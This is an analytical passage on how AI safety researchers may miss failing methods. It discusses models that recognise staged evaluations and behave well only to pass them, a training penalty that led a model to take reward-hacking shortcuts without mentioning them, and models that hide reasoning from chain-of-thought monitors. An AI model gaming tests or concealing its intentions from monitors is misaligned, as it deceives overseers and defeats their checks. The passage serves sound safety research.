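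People drop a bad method only if they can see that it is bad. A chess player who blunders usually finds out within a few moves, but a flawed safety method can keep giving reassuring results until something serious goes wrong.

### Tests that a model recognises

Safety researchers often test a model by putting it in a made-up situation where it could do harm. They might tell it that it handles email for a company, then leave a message in the inbox saying that a manager plans to replace it. They run many such scenarios and record how often the model lies, makes threats or sabotages the plan. The results predict how the model will behave in real use only if it acts the same way there as in the tests.

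It is becoming harder to assume that safety researchers would notice a familiar method failing. In November 2026 Anthropic reported that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, voiced suspicion of being tested more often than its other recent models did, and that this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that in tests of a pre-release version, the model considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

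An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the scenarios it takes to be real, and never in those it suspects are tests. If s is the share of scenarios in which it suspects a test, researchers will observe

rate of misbehaviour = 10% × (1 − s)

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the scenarios where it doesn't suspect a test, and never where it does. If it suspects a test in 20% of scenarios, researchers will see misbehaviour in 8% of all scenarios. If a later version suspects a test in 96%, they will see 0.4%. In 1,000 scenarios they would count 4 cases instead of 80, although the model would act just as badly in real use. The example is deliberately extreme, since a model can wonder whether it is in a test without behaving any differently.

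Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how, in 2025, the rate of misbehaviour in Anthropic's tests unexpectedly fell to 0% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it deliberately chose the most ethical action to pass them. Anthropic's researchers compared the numbers inside the network for a pair of contrasting prompts and found a pattern associated with suspecting a test. When they subtracted this pattern as the model ran, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time.

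The 8% is only a rough estimate of how often the model would misbehave if it suspected nothing. The true rate could be higher, because the researchers removed only part of the suspicion. The intervention may also have caused some of the misbehaviour, because changing a network's internal numbers can have side effects. DeepMind's team describes these side effects as a core difficulty with this kind of work.

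A *visible failure* gives researchers a reason to doubt their method, while a *silent failure* looks like success. With staged scenarios, the difference might look like this:

| What happens | What researchers would probably conclude | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| The model writes that the scenario looks fake and that it will behave well for that reason | The test did not work | Visible |
| The model passes, then does the same harmful thing in real use | The test did not work, but they learn this too late | Visible |
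| Misbehaviour suddenly falls to zero | Something may be wrong with the test | Partly visible |
| Misbehaviour falls a little with each version, and the model never mentions tests | The models are getting safer | Silent |

Anthropic's result was strange enough to invite a second look. A fall from 8% to 6% might not have seemed strange, especially if the company had just introduced a new safety technique and expected an improvement.

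Researchers who realise that a model recognises their tests may still fixate on staged scenarios. The obvious response is to make the scenarios more realistic, since details that don't fit together can give a test away. This may well help, but it may also be a case of refining a familiar method instead of looking for a better one. DeepMind's team expects it to be very difficult to keep making scenarios realistic enough. A different approach is to rely less on staging and observe what models do in their normal work. At least one major developer already does more than run staged tests. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), OpenAI monitors its models during training and internal use, and has automated agents search for misbehaviour.

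### A favourite method loses to a simpler one

Google DeepMind's interpretability team is a well-documented case of researchers finding a weakness in a method they had worked on for a long time. The team spent much of 2024 on *sparse autoencoders* (SAEs). A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, which people can't read directly because each number usually plays a part in many unrelated concepts. An SAE is a separate network that learns to translate each list into a much longer one with only a few nonzero entries, and then to rebuild the original list from those entries. Researchers hoped that each entry, or *feature*, would match a concept that people could recognise.

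Researchers mostly judged sparse autoencoders (SAEs) by how accurately they reconstructed a model's activations from a small number of active features. DeepMind's team found designs that improved this score. But nobody had a list of the concepts a language model uses, so a better score did not show that the features matched them. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* points out that few studies had rigorously compared SAEs with standard alternatives.

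In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) later showed how misleading the score could be. They tested four leading designs on artificial data they had created, whose true features they knew. Three of the designs found only 7–9% of those features, yet accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. Someone who saw only the 71% figure would have thought the method was working fairly well.

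DeepMind's team had doubts of its own by March 2025, when Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported trying SAEs on the practical task of detecting users' requests for help in causing harm. They trained detectors on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 that differed from the training examples. Some of the harmful requests included wording designed to get round a model's refusals, and some of the harmless ones quoted harmful text but asked only for an innocent task, such as repeating it in capital letters.

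The competitor was a *linear probe*, a simple detector that multiplies each of the model's internal numbers by a fixed weight and adds up the results. The probe was almost perfect, even on the unfamiliar examples. A detector that used a single SAE feature could not fit even the training examples. One that used about 20 features fitted them and did well on similar requests, but it was distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

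Smith and colleagues had predicted the opposite, expecting a detector built from a few meaningful concepts to ignore accidental patterns in the examples. Looking at the features did help them find one such pattern, that only the harmless examples contained questions. Correcting this before the comparison slightly favoured the linear probe, which might otherwise have learned the same false clue. They thought they could have found the problem without SAEs, given more time.

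The team would not have changed its plans over one poor result, but other groups had similar results. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple methods could match SAEs even on some jobs where SAEs had first looked promising, such as spotting poor-quality data. DeepMind's team gave SAE research a lower priority without abandoning the tools. It later released SAEs for every layer of ten models so that other researchers could use them, according to Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*. The team still considers SAEs useful for discovering things in a model that nobody thought to look for.

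This case counts against the simplest version of the view that experience blinds people. The team had invested heavily in SAEs, yet it designed a fair test that the method could fail, and published the result when it did. They also saw the danger of fixation, writing that "we have a hammer and are looking for a nail". As in the chess experiments, they already knew the better solution, since linear probes were a standard tool.

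But the team later judged that it had progressed much more slowly in 2024 than it could have, because it had measured the wrong thing. This was not necessarily an Einstellung effect. The researchers had deliberately bet that SAEs might make many other tasks far easier, and the chance of such a large benefit can justify months of work even if a simpler tool does better at first. The case also involved familiar language models, so it does not show how the same people would react to a new kind of system.

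The team now judges its work by practical tasks with measurable results. Researchers start with the simplest methods, such as changing the instructions, using a linear probe or reading the model's written reasoning, and develop something more complicated only when those fail. This makes it harder to stick with a complicated method out of habit, but it helps less when a simple method fails without anyone noticing, because researchers would have no reason to try another. The team gives the example of a lie detector that catches only open admissions, such as "I should lie now", and so could get an excellent score in tests but still miss a model that deceives people strategically.

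Some critics think the new approach has replaced one bad habit with another. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that researchers cannot pursue measurable results and real understanding side by side, because the results come to dominate. If so, researchers may neglect the understanding they would need when a system changes and the old measurements no longer mean the same thing. DeepMind would presumably reply that people who seek understanding without measurable tests can't tell whether they have found any.

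### Shortcuts that a model stopped mentioning

Reading a model's written reasoning is one of the most useful safety methods, because a model that plans to cheat often writes out the plan first. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues recommended more investment in the method in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (July 2025), but warned that it was fragile and would miss some misbehaviour. They asked developers to consider how their training decisions might affect it.

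Google published a good example of the problem in October 2026, in Dragan and Popa's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* and a longer report. Models learn partly by attempting tasks graded by a computer program, and they sometimes find shortcuts that earn a good grade without doing the task properly. A model asked to write working software might write code that passes the grader's checks but doesn't otherwise work. In one training run, Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning.

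Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found that words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning during the run. But features of its solutions that tend to go with shortcuts became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who looked only at the words would have thought the penalty had worked.

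Together, these figures suggest a larger change than either does alone. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them silently. If the number of shortcuts grew by 26%, it would take 126 at the end, about 46 of them silently. Silent shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled while the visible signs in the reasoning fell. This is only an estimate, because the 26% refers to signs of shortcuts, not confirmed cases.

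In a comparable Google run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often as before. This is evidence that the penalty caused the model's silence about them in the main run. The main run was small and was not part of any model Google released, so the exact figures may not apply to larger runs.

As with SAEs, researchers found the problem by comparing the usual measurement with a separate one, in this case what the model wrote with what it did. They could also inspect the shortcuts directly in the solutions, which Anthropic could not do when its test score fell to zero. Experience probably helped, because safety researchers had been discussing this danger for more than a year. Experts learn to look for the known ways a method can fail, much as strong chess players learn which small details spoil a familiar plan.

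OpenAI's Astra model is closer to the case that worries the critics, because a design change seems to have weakened a familiar method. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) passes on reports that Astra uses "recurrent depth". This generally means running information through the same parts of a network several times before the model produces its next word, so more of the reasoning can happen without appearing as text. Within days of the first report, safety researchers warned that Astra showed less of its reasoning. Constantin (2026) notes in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that OpenAI's chief scientist had helped write the 2025 warning.

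These researchers soon saw that the method was at risk, but they may have known what to look for because of the news about Astra's design. The change would have been harder to detect from test results alone, because a monitor that reads a model's reasoning finds fewer bad intentions both when the model has fewer and when it stops writing them down.

Researchers can also see a change coming but misjudge its speed. In May 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute warned that oversight of AI systems was likely to get harder. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reported that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

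### Counting the failures that people miss

None of these cases shows how often safety researchers notice that a method is failing. Researchers can write only about the failures they have found, so the published examples could be equally impressive whether they noticed every failure or one in ten.

Sometimes a failure comes to light only later. In *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, Cheng (2026) points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was unusually good at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning. This ability could help a model hide its intentions from a monitor. Nobody knew about it when the model came out because the test that measures it did not yet exist. This gap in knowledge was not necessarily an Einstellung effect, but it shows that a model can have a property important to safety for some time before anyone measures it.

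Researchers could estimate how many faults they have missed by having two teams examine the same system separately. Suppose one team finds ten faults and the other finds eight, with four in common. The second team found 40% of the first team's faults, so its eight faults are probably about 40% of the total. That suggests there are about 20 faults. The teams found 14 different ones between them, which leaves about six that both missed.

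This calculation assumes that one team is no more likely to find a fault if the other team found it too. If both teams learned the same methods, they will tend to find the same faults and miss the same ones, which makes the estimate too low. The estimate is least reliable when fixation is most widespread. For example, two teams that found the same 10 faults would conclude that they had found everything, even if there were 20 more that their shared method could not detect.

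A better way is to plant faults and see who finds them. In one exercise that DeepMind's team describes, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and other researchers who did not know the goal tried to discover it. Since the organisers know the answer, they can count both misses and successes. The same method could test the Einstellung effect directly.

### A two-solution problem for safety researchers

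The test could use ten copies of a small model that keeps learning from its users. The experimenters would train five of them to develop a fault, such as recommending dangerous doses of medicine, after about 50 conversations. Participants would know that five copies were faulty and would have to find the most accurate way to identify them. The familiar method is to ask each copy a set of test questions once. The better method is to ask the questions again after each copy has had 60 simulated conversations.

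| | Two-solution version | One-solution version |
|---|---|---|
| Fault at the start | Faintly present | Absent |
| Result of testing once | Five copies do worse than the rest, and four of these are faulty | All ten copies do equally well |
| Accuracy of testing once | 8 of 10 copies classified correctly | No better than guessing |
| Accuracy of testing again after 60 conversations | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

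In the two-solution version, testing once divides the copies into five good and five bad, as participants expect. In the one-solution version, participants can easily tell that testing once fails, because they know half the copies are faulty.

The experimenters would randomly assign people to the two versions. They would allow plenty of time and pay well for accuracy, so that participants would have little reason to stop early to save effort. They would also mix in unrelated problems, as Sheridan and Reingold did, to disguise the purpose. Participants would write down every method they considered and why they rejected it, which would help to distinguish people who never thought of the better method from those who considered it and decided against it.

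The main result would be the difference between the two versions in the share of people who find the better method. Suppose 90% of senior researchers find it in the one-solution version and 60% in the two-solution version, compared with 40% and 30% of newcomers. The familiar method would have lowered the senior researchers' success rate by 30 percentage points and the newcomers' by only 10. But senior researchers would be twice as likely as newcomers to find the better method when the familiar one was available.

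To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference between the gaps, the experiment would need about 150 people in each of the four groups, or 600 altogether, which is a lot for a small field. If each person solved six different problems, three in each version, about 100 people might be enough, depending on how similar each person's results were across problems.

The experimenters would need to record more than years of experience. They could measure skill with separate safety problems that contain no tempting familiar solution. They would also ask how many kinds of AI system each person had worked on, how often a method they relied on had stopped working, and how much attention they paid to other fields. The three views then make different predictions:

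| View | Who should show the largest gap | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Experience blinds people | The researchers with the most years in the field | The gap stays the same or shrinks as years increase |
| Enough expertise frees people | Competent researchers, with little or no gap among the most skilled | The most skilled show as large a gap as the rest |
| Surroundings decide (Dane) | Researchers who have used the same methods on similar systems and pay little attention to other fields | Varied work and outside interests make no difference among equally skilled people |

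The problems would have to vary in difficulty. If they were all easy, the most skilled researchers would solve both versions every time, and if they were too hard, newcomers would fail both. Either group would then show no gap between the versions and appear to resist the familiar idea, whether or not they could.

Even a well-designed experiment would probably underestimate the effect in real research, because asking for the most accurate method hints that the obvious one may not be the best.

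The most informative participants would be highly skilled researchers who had spent six years working only on language models. They should often miss the better method in the two-solution version if experience blinds people, but usually find it if enough expertise overcomes that blindness. Dane's view also predicts that they would often miss it, but that equally skilled colleagues who had spent those years on several kinds of system would do better.
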